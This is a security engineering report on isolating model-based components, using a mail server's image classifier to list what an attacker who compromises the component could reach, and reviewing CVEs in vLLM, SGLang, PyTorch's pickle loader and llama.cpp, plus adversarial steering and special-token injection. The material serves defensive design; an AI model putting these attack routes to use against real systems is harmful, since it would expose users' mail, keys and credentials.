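# In-process and out-of-process isolation of AI components: what a compromised component can reach

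## Processes, privileges and the two ways a model-based component is compromised

A program can run a machine-learning model in-process or out-of-process. To run it in-process, the program calls the model as a library, so the model's code executes inside the program's own memory and with the program's permissions. To run it out-of-process, the program starts a second operating-system process for the model and exchanges data with it through a channel. Both arrangements produce the same answers, but if an attacker takes control of the model's code, the arrangement determines what else the attacker can reach.

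Engineers were splitting programs for this reason long before they put neural networks in them. This is called software compartmentalization, which means dividing a program into parts and giving each part only the permissions its job requires. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of 211 research efforts and 61 production systems, trace the application-level work of the 2000s back to OpenSSH and the mail servers qmail and Postfix. Google built its Chrome browser on a similar plan. Reis, Barth and Pizano (2009), in *Browser Security*, describe a privileged process that keeps the cookies and browsing history and provides network access, and a restricted process that parses web pages and decodes images. The two communicate by messages. But Lefeuvre and colleagues judge that compartmentalization is still "far from being a common engineering practice".

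In this report, the model-based component is the part of a program that runs a trained model, including the code that decodes the model's inputs, loads its weights and parses its outputs. The host program calls the component and acts on its output.

### The mail server and its image model

For example, a mail server might accept messages from anyone on the internet. It holds the password for the database where it stores mailboxes, and a private TLS key that proves its identity on encrypted connections. It has open connections to the database and to its users' mail programs, and its memory always contains other people's mail. The server uses an image model to check each image attachment for harmful content, such as a fake bank notice, and delivers the message if the model classifies the image as harmless. An attacker can therefore reach the model without an account by sending an image to any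 email address on the server.

The model-based component here has five parts, and the neural network proper is only one of them.

| Part | What it does | Usual language | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | Turns a compressed file (JPEG, PNG) into a grid of pixels | C or C++ | Every attachment |
| Preprocessing | Resizes and rescales the pixels; in a text model, a tokenizer cuts the text into numbered pieces instead | C, C++ or Rust, often under a Python interface | Every attachment |
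| Weights loader | Reads the file of trained parameters into memory | Python over C++ | Start-up |
| Inference code | Computes the model's layers on the processor or graphics card | C++ and its GPU dialects | Every attachment |
| Output parser | Turns the resulting numbers or text into a verdict | Python, or the host program's language | Every attachment |

The language column matters because C and C++ are memory-unsafe, meaning nothing in the language stops a faulty program from reading or writing past the end of the space it reserved. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a coding rule of the open-source project behind Chrome, puts C, C++ and assembly in this class and counts Go, Rust, Python and Java as safe. It also cites a 2019 estimate by Matt Miller of Microsoft that about 70% of the vulnerabilities fixed by security updates each year are memory-safety problems. In Chromium's own tracker, as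 of March 2019, all but about 5 of 130 public critical bugs obviously came from memory corruption. These figures are old and come from browsers and operating systems, but image decoders are the kind of code they cover. The standard C implementation of PNG has also had memory-corruption bugs.

Calling the model from Python does not avoid this problem, since the Python function usually passes the data straight to compiled C or C++. Chromium treats such wrappers as unsafe, giving the example of an Android image class that looks like Java but passes the work to a C++ graphics library. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* starts from the same premise that developers in practice implement models in memory-unsafe languages, often with helper functions that parse complicated formats. The guidelines make an exception for models that only tokenize a string of text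 and then run inference, but not for models that process images.

The weights file is suspect for a different reason. A model file can describe a whole graph of computations, so loading one means parsing a complex format. On the mail server, the attacker controls every byte of the attachment but has no control over the weights, provided the operator who chose them has verified where they came from.

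### What a process is, and what it keeps apart

A process is a running program and the state the operating system keeps for it. *xv6* (Cox, Kaashoek and Morris, 2025), an MIT textbook built around a small teaching version of Unix, describes a process's memory as instructions, data and a stack, which organizes the function calls in progress. The kernel is a single program that provides services to processes and runs with hardware privileges they lack.

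Page tables keep the memory of two processes apart. Programs use virtual addresses, and each time an instruction reads or writes memory, the processor uses a table to translate the virtual address into a physical one. The table maps memory in blocks called pages, commonly of 4 kilobytes. The kernel maintains a separate table for each process, so the same virtual address can lead to different physical memory in two processes. If a physical page does not appear in a process's table, no ordinary instruction in that process can reach it. If code tries to use an address its table does not permit, the hardware raises a fault and the kernel sends the process a signal that, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables*, usually terminates it.

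Confined code is not allowed to edit its own page table, because only the kernel may change the memory that holds it. The code also cannot point the processor at a different table, because that takes a privileged instruction, which the processor will not execute for an ordinary process. This makes the page table an isolation boundary, meaning a separation enforced by something the confined code cannot modify. Checks that sit in the same memory as the code they restrict do not by themselves give this assurance. The boundary still depends on the kernel being correct, and the xv6 guide's *Process overview* warns that a malicious program may trick the kernel or the hardware into circumventing it.

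Without the kernel, a process can only compute on its own memory. To open a file, send data over the network or start another process, it must make a system call, a special instruction that raises the hardware privilege level and jumps to an entry point the kernel has chosen. Kernel code there examines the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns. Because the kernel fixes the entry point, a process cannot jump into the middle of the kernel and skip the checks.

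Many of those checks use the user ID, an integer that the kernel associates with each process. Processes have separate memory but ordinarily share one file system, according to course notes from the University of Illinois, so file permissions are needed to keep one process from another's files. Each file has an owner, and the kernel compares the process's ID with the owner's. Linux keeps four kinds of user ID per process, which are listed in the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. The filesystem ID governs file access, though it normally equals the "effective" ID, which governs most other things. The kernel also uses these credentials to decide which other processes a process may send signals to. The IDs apply to the whole process, so a library function in the mail server does not get a less privileged user ID of its own.

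An open file descriptor is another small integer, an index into a table the kernel keeps of the files, devices and network connections that a process has open. On Unix systems, the kernel checks permission to use a file when the process opens it, and afterwards the process needs only the descriptor. So if the mail server has an open connection to its database and has already logged in, any code in the same process can use the descriptor to send queries without knowing the password.

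In a library call, unlike a message to another process, the processor jumps to another address in the same process. The page table, user ID and descriptor table do not change, and the arguments are often just pointers into the caller's memory. The image decoder does not need the TLS key, but nothing prevents its instructions from reading the key.

A message goes through the kernel. The mail server might write the attachment's bytes into a pipe, which is a small kernel buffer with one descriptor for writing and another for reading. The component reads the bytes into its own memory, processes them, and writes a verdict into a second pipe. This is called inter-process communication, or IPC. A pointer sent this way would be useless because the receiver uses a different page table. Processes can also share memory, which avoids the copying. Lefeuvre and colleagues find that this approach disrupts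 existing software less but can give a misleading impression of security.

Two separate processes do not necessarily have different privileges. On Unix, a process creates another with the system call fork, and the child starts with an exact copy of the parent's memory, a copy of its descriptor table and the same user IDs. A child forked from the running mail server would start with the database password and the TLS key in its memory. A second call, exec, replaces that memory with a new program but, as Cox and colleagues explain, preserves the table of open files. The user ID normally survives as well, so the child keeps both unless a developer deliberately removes them.

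### Code execution and steered output

An attacker who sends the mail server an image can be after either of two results, and isolation affects them very differently.

In a code-execution compromise, the attacker runs instructions they choose inside the component. On the mail server, this would typically begin with a malformed picture that triggers a memory error in the decoder. If the attacker can exploit the error, the processor runs the attacker's program instead of the developer's.

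A recent case involved vLLM, a widely used inference engine (server software that loads a model, batches requests and runs it). In February 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2026-22778*, which covers vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1. The JPEG 2000 decoder that vLLM reached through two common media libraries, OpenCV and FFmpeg, had a memory flaw. vLLM's error reply to an invalid image also disclosed a memory address, which weakened the memory layout randomization that normally makes such flaws hard to exploit. Together, the two flaws could allow remote code execution. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* page rates the problem Critical and places the decoder flaw in vLLM's video handling. Both flaws were in the software around the neural network, so a review of the model alone would have missed them.

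When an attacker steers a model's output, the component's code runs as written, but the attacker's input determines the answer. For example, the attacker might adjust the pixels of the fake bank notice until the model scores it as harmless and the mail server delivers it. No memory error has occurred, and there is no faulty line of code to patch. Under Chromium's guidelines for models, developers must assume that an attacker who can control any input to a model can control all of its output. This probably overstates what real attacks can achieve, since attackers' control over the output varies between models. It is still a sensible design rule, because the host program cannot detect at run time which answers have been steered.

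The harm an attacker can do by steering a model's output depends on how the host program uses that output. If the model returns one number, the attacker gets a wrong verdict on one message. If it returns a written description and the mail server pastes the text into a database query, the attacker may be able to make the server misuse its own access. Security engineers call a privileged program tricked in this way a confused deputy. The defences are mostly limits that the host program places on the actions an answer can trigger.

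An attacker with code execution can do everything that steering allows, since they can make the component return any verdict. Steering leads to code execution only if the model's output triggers a fault in the code that reads it. To guard against this, the Chromium project wants model output either parsed in a sandboxed process or restricted to simple types such as an array of numbers. Moving the component into its own process can greatly reduce what an attacker gains from code execution, but a wrong verdict sent through a pipe still misleads the mail server.

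### Blast radius, and whom to protect from whom

The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can read, change or stop after compromising it. Lefeuvre and colleagues define three corresponding properties for a protection domain, their term for a set of code that shares identical permissions. Confidentiality means that code cannot read outside its domain, integrity means that it cannot write outside its domain, and availability means that it cannot keep other domains from executing normally.

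When the image model runs in-process, an attacker who gains code execution in the decoder can compromise the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the whole mail server. The attacker can read the key, the password and whatever mail is in memory, alter messages before delivery, and stop the service by crashing it. Steering the model's verdict affects much less, at least where the server uses the verdict only to deliver or withhold one message.

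Lefeuvre and colleagues treat integrity as a prerequisite for the other properties. Availability, for example, depends on integrity because someone who can overwrite another part's memory can also make it crash. Availability is the hardest property to get from a process boundary. A component in its own process can crash without crashing the mail server, but mail still stops if the server then waits forever for a reply. Lefeuvre and colleagues therefore call availability a property of the whole system, because it depends on how all the parts interact and fail. They found that very few research designs attempt it.

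Which side the boundary should protect depends on the trust model, and Lefeuvre and colleagues reduce the possibilities to three. A sandbox protects the rest of the system from an untrusted part by reducing that part's privileges. A safebox protects one trusted part, typically a store of cryptographic keys, by reducing the privileges of everything else. Under mutual distrust, neither side has privileges over the other.

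The mail server needs a sandbox because only one identifiable component is suspect, and that component holds little that must be kept secret from the server, which already has the attachment. A safebox around the TLS key would be a worthwhile addition, but a decoder running inside the rest of the server could still read everyone's mail. Mutual distrust would make sense if, say, a vendor wanted to keep proprietary weights secret from the server's operator. It also has more overhead, because the system must enforce restrictions on every part instead of only one side.

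A single sandbox still leaves users exposed to each other. If the same long-running component examines every user's attachments, an attacker who takes it over through one message can read the pictures that arrive in the next. Preventing this requires separating processes by whose data they handle as well as by what code they run, with a fresh or dedicated process for each user or message, as some web servers do with their worker processes.

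## Listing what the component can reach as a library call

Before deciding where a model-based component should run, an engineer needs to know what an attacker would gain by taking it over where it runs now. To find out, the engineer assumes that the attacker already runs code inside the component and lists everything that code could use. The list does not depend on any particular bug, so fixing one bug does not shorten it.

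The list should describe the running process, because source code does not show which secrets the operator's configuration supplied or which connections the server has opened since it started. Linux presents much of this information under /proc, a directory with a set of file-like entries for each process.

### Taking the inventory

Code in the process can read and write the process's memory without a system call, so the list starts with memory. The /proc entry `maps` lists the regions of a process's memory and whether the process may read, write or execute each one. The entry doesn't show what the regions contain, so the engineer also has to find out which secrets the program loads and how long it keeps them. On the mail server, these are the TLS key, the database password and the mail passing through. When a C program frees a block of memory, much of the content usually stays there until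 something overwrites it, so a message delivered a minute ago may still be readable.

Memory also holds function pointers, which are addresses of code that the program will jump to later. The mail server might keep one for the routine it calls after an attachment passes the check. An attacker who overwrites it changes what the server does with every later message. Earlier in an attack, someone who can only write a few bytes to the wrong place can sometimes gain full code execution by overwriting a function pointer.

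Environment variables are named strings that a process receives when it starts. Operators often use them to pass in passwords and access tokens, and any library in the process can read them with one function call. The `environ` entry lists the variables the process started with.

The entry `fd` lists the open file descriptors. An attacker can use them to query the database over the existing connection and to accept new connections on the socket where the server listens for incoming mail.

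The list also includes files that the server has not opened but that its user ID could open. The simplest way to find them is to log in under that ID and search the disk for everything it can read or write. Write access to the server's own program files or start-up scripts deserves particular attention, because an attacker who changes those can return after a restart.

What the component can reach can depend on when its code runs. Many mail servers start as root, the administrator account, because Unix traditionally reserves low-numbered network ports such as 25 for privileged processes. They then switch to an ordinary user ID. If the server loads the model's weights before the switch, any code an attacker hid in the weights file runs as root. If the server lowers only its effective user ID, the process keeps a saved ID that lets any code in it switch back to root. The `status` entry shows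 all these IDs, and the engineer should check it during start-up and again when the server is handling mail.

Unless something restricts it, a process can open a connection to any address the machine can reach, including internal services that accept requests from the mail server's address without a password. On a rented virtual machine, the process can usually also reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives programs on the machine their configuration and often temporary credentials for the cloud account. Some providers require a program to obtain a session token before making any other request to this service. This helps against an attacker who can only make a program fetch one address, but an attacker who runs code can make both requests.

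The process can also start other programs, such as a command shell, and these may keep running after the mail server crashes. The process can make any system call that the kernel offers to an ordinary process, which on Linux means several hundred. Each call lets the attacker pass chosen arguments to kernel code, and a flaw in that code could give them control of the whole machine. Access to the graphics card exposes more kernel code, because programs use the card through a driver that runs partly in the kernel.

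The table shows the procedure applied to the mail server. In this example, the server runs on a rented virtual machine with a graphics card, and the operator passes a token for the backup storage in an environment variable.

| What the code can use | On the mail server | What the attacker reads, changes or stops |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and passwords in memory | TLS key, database password | Reads both, and can then impersonate the server from another machine |
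| Other users' data in memory | Mail in transit, remnants of delivered mail | Reads all of it; changes messages before delivery |
| Function pointers | The routine that follows a "harmless" verdict | Changes how the server handles later messages; stops the server by crashing it |
| Environment variables | Token for the backup storage | Reads the token, then the backups; may be able to delete them |
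| Open files and sockets | Database connection, users' connections, listening socket | Reads and changes any mailbox the server can; stops service by closing connections |
| Files open to the user ID | Configuration, queue of undelivered mail, logs | Reads the configuration; deletes queued mail; edits logs that record the attack |
| Network | Internal services, the internet | Reads from services that trust the server's address; sends stolen mail out |
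| Cloud metadata | Temporary credentials for the cloud account | Reads the credentials; changes or stops whatever they permit |
| Starting programs | A shell and the installed tools | Runs tools that may outlive the mail server |
| System calls | Every call open to an ordinary process | With a kernel flaw, reads, changes or stops anything on the machine |
| Graphics card | The card and its driver | Reads the model's data on the card; stops classification by occupying it |

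To do its work, the component needs only to read the attachment and the weights, use the graphics card and return a verdict. It has the other access in the table only because it shares a process with the mail server.

### Where untrusted bytes meet code

To gain this access, an attacker usually needs a bug in code that interprets bytes from outside. An image model interprets such bytes in several places, and the sender of a message does not control all of those bytes.

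| Parsing point | Who supplies the bytes | On the mail server | Documented flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media decoder | Anyone who can send a request | Runs on every attachment | vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 |
| Tensor loader | Clients that send arrays of numbers | Absent, since senders supply only images | vLLM, CVE-2025-62164 |
| Template renderer | The publisher of the model file | Present only if the model also takes text | SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 |
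| Weights loader | The publisher of the model file | Runs at start-up | PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2026-24747 |
| Output parser | The model, and whoever steers it | Runs on every verdict | vLLM, CVE-2025-9141 |

An advisory describes what a flaw could allow, which is weaker evidence than a record of someone exploiting it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rates exploitation in many public vulnerability records as "none", "poc" (a proof of concept exists) or "active". It usually assigns the rating within days of publication, so "none" is little evidence of what attackers did later.

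The vLLM media flaw is the closest match to the mail server's situation. An attacker could send the engine the URL of a video, which the engine then fetched and decoded. According to Red Hat, the decoder could write past the end of a block on the heap, the area of memory from which a program takes space as it runs. vLLM's error message also disclosed a memory address, which cut the search for the randomized memory layout from 4 billion guesses to about 8, according to NVD. A wrong guess will often crash the process, but with so few guesses needed, an attack might succeed after a handful of restarts.

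A default vLLM installation required no login, according to vLLM's advisory, but the attack needed a server running a video model. In vLLM, the process that receives clients' requests also decodes media. It would have held their prompts, media and answers, any access key the operator had set, and any tokens in its environment. It also had network access so that it could fetch videos. The mail server's component could do without network access, because the server already has the attachment.

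Red Hat describes the result as full compromise of the affected system. The attacker's reach beyond the process would depend on the process's user ID and any container around it. vLLM's advisory presents the chain as a working route to code execution, but CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 3 February 2026, in the CVE record that the NVD entry is based on.

The tensor flaw shows that data can be dangerous even when it contains no instructions. A tensor is an array of numbers, and vLLM let clients send prompt embeddings, which are tensors that stand in for the text of a prompt. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. To expand it, the program writes each value at its stated position in a full-sized array, and if that position is outside the array, the value overwrites other memory. vLLM checked that the input was a tensor with a permitted number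 type, but not that the positions were inside the array. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM used to load the tensor, had switched off its own position checks by default.

OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, says that anyone with access to this interface could crash the server, but describes code execution only as a potential result. The compromised process would again have been the one that receives requests, with access to the same prompts and tokens. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) shows that CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 24 November 2025.

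vLLM 0.11.1 only partly fixed the bug. It disabled prompt embeddings by default, but operators who turned them on were still vulnerable. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) lists 0.13.0 as the version that added the missing validation. The first advisory lists PyTorch 2.8.0 as the version that disabled PyTorch's checks, while the second lists roughly 2.0, so an operator who used the PyTorch version to rule out the bug could have been wrong.

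SGLang, another inference engine, could be attacked through a model file. Along with the weights, a GGUF model file can contain a chat template, which specifies how to arrange a conversation into a single text for the model. SGLang processed these templates with Jinja2, a Python template language that evaluates expressions inside the text. It used Jinja2's ordinary mode, which lets a malicious template run any Python code. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that the code ran when a request reached SGLang's reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. An ordinary user could have sent that request, because the attacker only had to publish the model and get someone to load it.

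The template's code would have run with all the privileges of the SGLang service, including access to users' queries and documents and to any tokens in its environment. CERT/CC lists compromise of the host, movement to other machines and theft of data as potential consequences, which would depend on what a particular installation could reach. The evidence for code execution is stronger than in the vLLM cases. CISA rated exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept) on the day of publication, according to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database.

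CERT/CC received no response or patch from SGLang's maintainers during coordination, though Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* reports that the project later merged a fix from the community. CERT/CC recommends Jinja2's sandboxed mode, which is a restriction inside the same process. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the Python package llama_cpp_python had the same class of flaw in 2024 and that vLLM fixed one in late 2025. Developers seem to have kept treating templates as part of the model's data, without expecting them to contain programs.

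Model output can also end up running as code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* describe a flaw in vLLM's parser for tool calls, which are requests from a model to use an outside function. The parser passed output from the Qwen3-Coder model to a Python function that executes text as code, so a logged-in user who could steer that output could take over the server process and everything it held.

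### Why loading a weights file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch uses it by default when it saves a model. A PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that the archive keeps the model's numbers in separate entries and the pickle data in an entry called data.pkl. The pickle data describes how to reassemble the numbers into tensors and named layers.

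Pickle has to save almost any kind of object, including kinds a programmer defined for one project, so it stores instructions for rebuilding the object. A small interpreter in Python carries them out when the file is loaded. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. These instructions might normally call a function that rebuilds a tensor, but a malicious file can use them to call one that starts another program during loading, before the model has computed anything. The attack needs no memory error, so Python's memory safety does not prevent it.

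*BC-Breaking Change*, a PyTorch announcement about the library's defaults, calls pickle "inherently unsafe" for this reason. It cites a real attack on large computing clusters by a ByteDance intern. What the attacker gains depends on what loads the file. A mail server at start-up might hold root privileges. A training job would hold its dataset and saved models, and a researcher's laptop would hold their login keys. Some inference engines have also used pickle for messages between their processes.

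Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, developed the safetensors format to avoid the problem. A safetensors file begins with a plain-text header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the rest is numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader only has to check the header and copy the data. Snyk, a security company, lists safetensors among the formats that cannot carry code that runs on loading, and pickle and ONNX, another common model format, among those that can. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts the safetensors project, according to SecurityBrief.

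Safetensors stops a model file from running code through pickle, but its loader could still have an ordinary bug, and a model may come with Python files or a chat template that the engine runs separately. The SGLang attack did not use pickle. The format also doesn't show whether someone trained the model to approve fake bank notices.

### PyTorch's restricted loading

For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch has a restricted loader, which a program selects with `weights_only=True`. This loader does not import anything while it reads the file. It permits only the functions and classes needed to rebuild tensors and some simple types, plus any the programmer has added to an allowlist. PyTorch made this setting the default in version 2.6.

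A program can still turn off the restricted loader. When the loader rejects a file, its error message lists `weights_only=False` as an option for trusted sources, and a developer in a hurry may well use it. The environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` also disables the restriction wherever the code does not set `weights_only` explicitly. Someone taking the inventory should look for both.

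The restriction has failed even when it was on. PyTorch's older documentation exempted restricted mode from its warning about malicious files. In April 2025, the project disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a model file run commands despite `weights_only=True`. In the advisory text reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, says he had proved this. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

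The weakness appears to have been in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's computations together with its weights. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a second-hand summary of a 2025 talk, describes a separate loading path with more than 2,000 built-in operations, some of which could read and write files. It reports that the researchers were able to execute code in vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. If so, an attacker would have had the same access as those programs, including to the access tokens that people often keep on machines that download models.

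A second flaw followed in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a crafted file that could corrupt memory in versions of the restricted loader before 2.10.0 and potentially lead to code execution in the process that opened it. Three days after publication, CISA listed its exploitation status as "none". Comparitech's newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports a later demonstration at Black Hat Asia 2026 in which TorchScript files again reached a memory flaw with restricted loading on.

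In October 2025 a developer added the restricted loader's limits to PyTorch's documentation. It now says that the loader does not prevent denial of service and that memory corruption may still be possible. It also warns that a file can load without error and produce an object that causes corruption later, as happened with vLLM's sparse tensors. The loader now always checks the positions in sparse tensors when the restriction is on, but *torch.load* still carries a warning never to load data from an untrusted source, with no exception for restricted mode.

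The restricted loader is therefore worth using, but an operator should not rely on it to contain a file from an unknown publisher. PyTorch's security policy (Debian's copy of *SECURITY.md*) recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox such as a container or virtual machine. For the mail server, the operator should choose a safetensors file from a verified publisher and load it after the server drops root privileges. If the publisher offers only pickle, the operator can convert the file once, in a sandbox on a machine that holds no secrets, and copy only the safetensors file to the server.

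## Deciding whether it needs its own process, and what that costs

An attacker who took over the image model inside the mail server would gain access to almost everything the server has. Running the model in a separate process would block most of that access, but it requires time, memory and engineering work, and some components are safe enough without it. Chromium's developers face the same choice whenever they add code that handles data from the web, and they have a short rule for making it.

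### The Rule of 2

Chromium asks its developers to combine no more than two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Its security team will generally not approve a new feature that has all three.

An input counts as untrustworthy if it comes from a source the program has no reason to trust, such as an arbitrary machine on the internet, or if its format has a complicated grammar. A grammar is the set of rules for turning a stream of bytes into a structured object. Complicated grammars are riskier because the decoder keeps branching on the values it reads, which gives an attacker more chances to trigger a bug. A JPEG file, for example, is full of lengths and tables that determine how the decoder reads the bytes that follow. A block of raw pixels with a width and a height is simple enough that a programmer can plausibly write a safe reader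 for it, whoever sent the data.

Rust counts as a safe implementation language, although programmers can switch off some of its checks in marked blocks. Chromium accepts such blocks if they are small, sit behind a safe interface and have comments explaining why they are correct, so that a reviewer can check each one on its own.

High privilege is relative. Chromium uses the term for any process that runs under a person's account, because the process can do anything that person can. The mail server also has high privilege, even after it gives up root, because its user ID still gives it access to everyone's mail.

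A developer whose code has all three properties must remove one. They can write the parser in a memory-safe language, run it in a process with few privileges, or verify cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted source. They can also convert the input to a simpler format in a low-privilege process and pass on only the result. For example, a sandboxed process might decode a PNG and send the bitmap to the browser's main process. If a malicious PNG takes over the sandboxed process, the attacker can still only send data to the main process, where a very simple reader accepts or rejects it. That reader could have a bug too, but it is small and easy to fuzz (test with huge numbers of malformed inputs).

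The Rule of 2 is a policy based on experience, and Chromium has no experiment showing that two is the right number. Chromium also breaks the rule in places. For example, its page on the rule says the Windows networking process is written in C++, handles plenty of untrusted data and is not sandboxed by default.

### Applying the rule to the image model

Chromium's guidelines for large models treat a model like any other memory-unsafe code. If a model processes complex untrusted data such as images, audio or video, developers can either run the whole model in a sandbox or have a sandboxed process convert the data to a safe format before it reaches the process that hosts the model. A bitmap counts as a safe format only in one fixed pixel layout.

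Some models include a decoder among their operations, and converting the attachment beforehand does not remove it. The guidelines therefore recommend disabling any custom operation in the model that might parse complex data.

The mail server has all three properties from the Rule of 2. Anyone can send it an attachment, the decoder is written in C, and the process can read every mailbox.

Verifying the source helps with model weights but not with attachments. A signature can prove which domain a message came from, but anyone can register a domain. Weights can be checked against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. Chromium allows a program to download a file over an untrusted connection if it checks the file against a hash received through a trusted channel. Once the developers have verified a model's origin, they may consider it as safe as the rest of Chrome's code.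 They still have to decide where to run it based on the data it processes, because decoding a stranger's JPEG in the mail server is unsafe even if the weights are trusted.

A memory-safe decoder is a better alternative. If the mail server decoded images in Rust and passed the model a fixed-size array, the inference code could stay in-process under Chromium's rules, even though it is in C++. But the decoder would have to cover every format the server accepts. The sender chooses the format, so keeping an old C decoder for one rare file type would leave the server as exposed as before.

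Changing the language also removes only some bugs. A memory-safe decoder can still run out of memory on an image with enormous dimensions, and if it runs inside the mail server's process, that could stop the server. A separate process would also limit the damage if someone slipped malicious code into one of the decoder's dependencies.

Put in order, the decision looks like this:

1. List every input to the component, with its source and format. Cross off the inputs whose source the program verifies cryptographically.
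2. Trace each remaining input to the compiled code that parses it. If all of that code is memory-safe, or the format is as simple as an array of fixed size, memory safety does not require a separate process.
3. Otherwise, look for a memory-safe parser that covers every format the program must accept. If there is one, use it and pass its output to the model in a simple format.
4. If there is none, move the parser into a process with few privileges. Move the inference code with it if the model parses complex data itself, or if the two are hard to separate.
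5. Consider what happens if the code that stays in-process crashes or hangs. If the host program could not tolerate that, move that code out as well.

Mail servers receive many image formats, including old ones, so the operator will probably get to step 4. Moving the whole component into its own process is then the simpler option. The mail server sends the attachment's bytes and receives a verdict, while the inference code and the graphics card's software stay out of the mail server's memory. Moving only the decoder makes sense if the inference code is already well tested, or if the operator wants a fresh decoder process for each message.

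### Text that is only tokenized

Chromium makes an exception for models that only tokenize text and then run inference. They can handle untrusted text without a sandbox because Chromium's guidelines do not count this as complex processing.

A flaw in the inference engine vLLM seems at first to contradict the exception. MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-44222, describes how text alone could crash a worker process. A model's vocabulary includes special tokens, which serve a control function instead of representing ordinary text. For example, one might mark where an image's data belongs in a prompt. If a user typed the name of such a marker, vLLM treated it as the actual token. It then tried to look up the dimensions of an image that nobody had sent, which raised an unhandled error. The flaw affected versions from 0.6.1 up to the fix in 0.20.0.

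According to Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders*, a reprint of vLLM's own advisory, a single request was enough to cause a denial of service. In some deployments the worker exited, and the service had less capacity until someone restarted the worker by hand.

CVE-2026-44222 affected only availability. The error was an IndexError, which Python raises when code tries to access a position outside a list. Python had checked the position and blocked the access. MITRE's record accordingly rates the effect on availability as high and the effects on confidentiality and integrity as none. The purpose of Chromium's exception is memory safety, which this vulnerability does not compromise.

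The exception would not have covered the affected installations anyway, because it applies to models that only ever tokenize text, and the flaw was in vLLM's code for models that also accept images or video. An operator who runs one of these multimodal models cannot rely on the exception, even for requests that contain only text.

A similar flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, is more worrying because it is a memory-safety failure. Ding and Xu, who found the vLLM flaw, describe it in *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference. They tried the same idea on Ollama, again with a model that accepts images. It caused an out-of-bounds memory access, and the kernel stopped the process. They warn that this may lead to further exploitation, but they demonstrated only crashes. They also built a fuzzer to look for ways to read or manipulate other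 users' conversations, and it found none. This is weak evidence that no such flaw exists, because they tested from outside, without using the source code.

The clearest counterexample to the exception is an older bug in llama.cpp, an inference program written in C and C++. NVD's *CVE-2025-52566 Detail* (2025) describes how its tokenizer mixed up signed and unsigned numbers when it compared sizes before copying tokens. Carefully manipulated text alone could make the program write past the end of a block on the heap. The bug was in the step that Chromium's guidelines treat as simple. The project fixed it in build b5721.

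Tokenizing text is much simpler than decoding a JPEG, and one bug does not make the exception unreasonable. An operator can rely on it if the tokenizer is written in a memory-safe language or its developers have fuzzed it thoroughly, but a new tokenizer in C++ should be treated like an image decoder. A text model called as a library can also crash the host program, so availability may justify a separate process even where memory safety does not.

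### What a call to another process costs

The most detailed measurements of splitting libraries out of an existing program come from Firefox. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes RLBox, a framework for sandboxing the libraries a C++ program uses. Narayan and colleagues applied it to six libraries that decode images, audio and video or decompress web pages. They ran Firefox 57 on two cores of a 4 GHz Intel i7-6700K, a desktop processor.

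RLBox can isolate a library in a separate process or with software fault isolation (SFI), in which compiled-in checks confine the library's memory accesses to one region of the shared process. Narayan and colleagues timed a call to an empty function both ways. A direct call took about 0.02 microseconds, and a call into an SFI sandbox took 0.22 microseconds.

The time taken to call another process depended on how the two sides waited for each other. A call took 0.47 µs with a spinlock, where the waiting process repeatedly checks a memory location until the answer appears. This keeps a processor core busy even when there is nothing to do. A call took 7.4 µs with a condition variable, where the waiting process sleeps until the kernel wakes it, leaving the core free for other work.

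When Firefox loaded real web pages from 11 sites, SFI raised page latency by 3%, while sandboxed processes that used only condition variables raised it by 167%. Narayan and colleagues reduced the increase for processes to 13% by using spinlocks for short, urgent tasks and condition variables for long ones, and by giving the sandboxed processes a core of their own. A program that needs all of its cores for other work might not get the same result.

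Creating a sandbox took about 1 ms with SFI and 2 ms with a process. A program can hide this delay by keeping a pool of sandboxes created in advance. On average, each SFI sandbox used 1.6 MB of memory and each process sandbox used 2.4 MB, mainly for its own stack, heap and copy of the library's code.

Calls into a sandbox can add substantial overhead on their own. *Isolation Without Taxation* (2021), a follow-up paper, compared several forms of SFI on a font-rendering library. In a hypothetical version where memory checks took no time but each call still had to save registers and switch stacks, rendering took 66% longer than without a sandbox. Native Client, a real SFI system from Google, added 92%, while a design with much faster calls added only 22.5%. For images wider than 480 pixels, the overhead was negligible because the library did more work per call.

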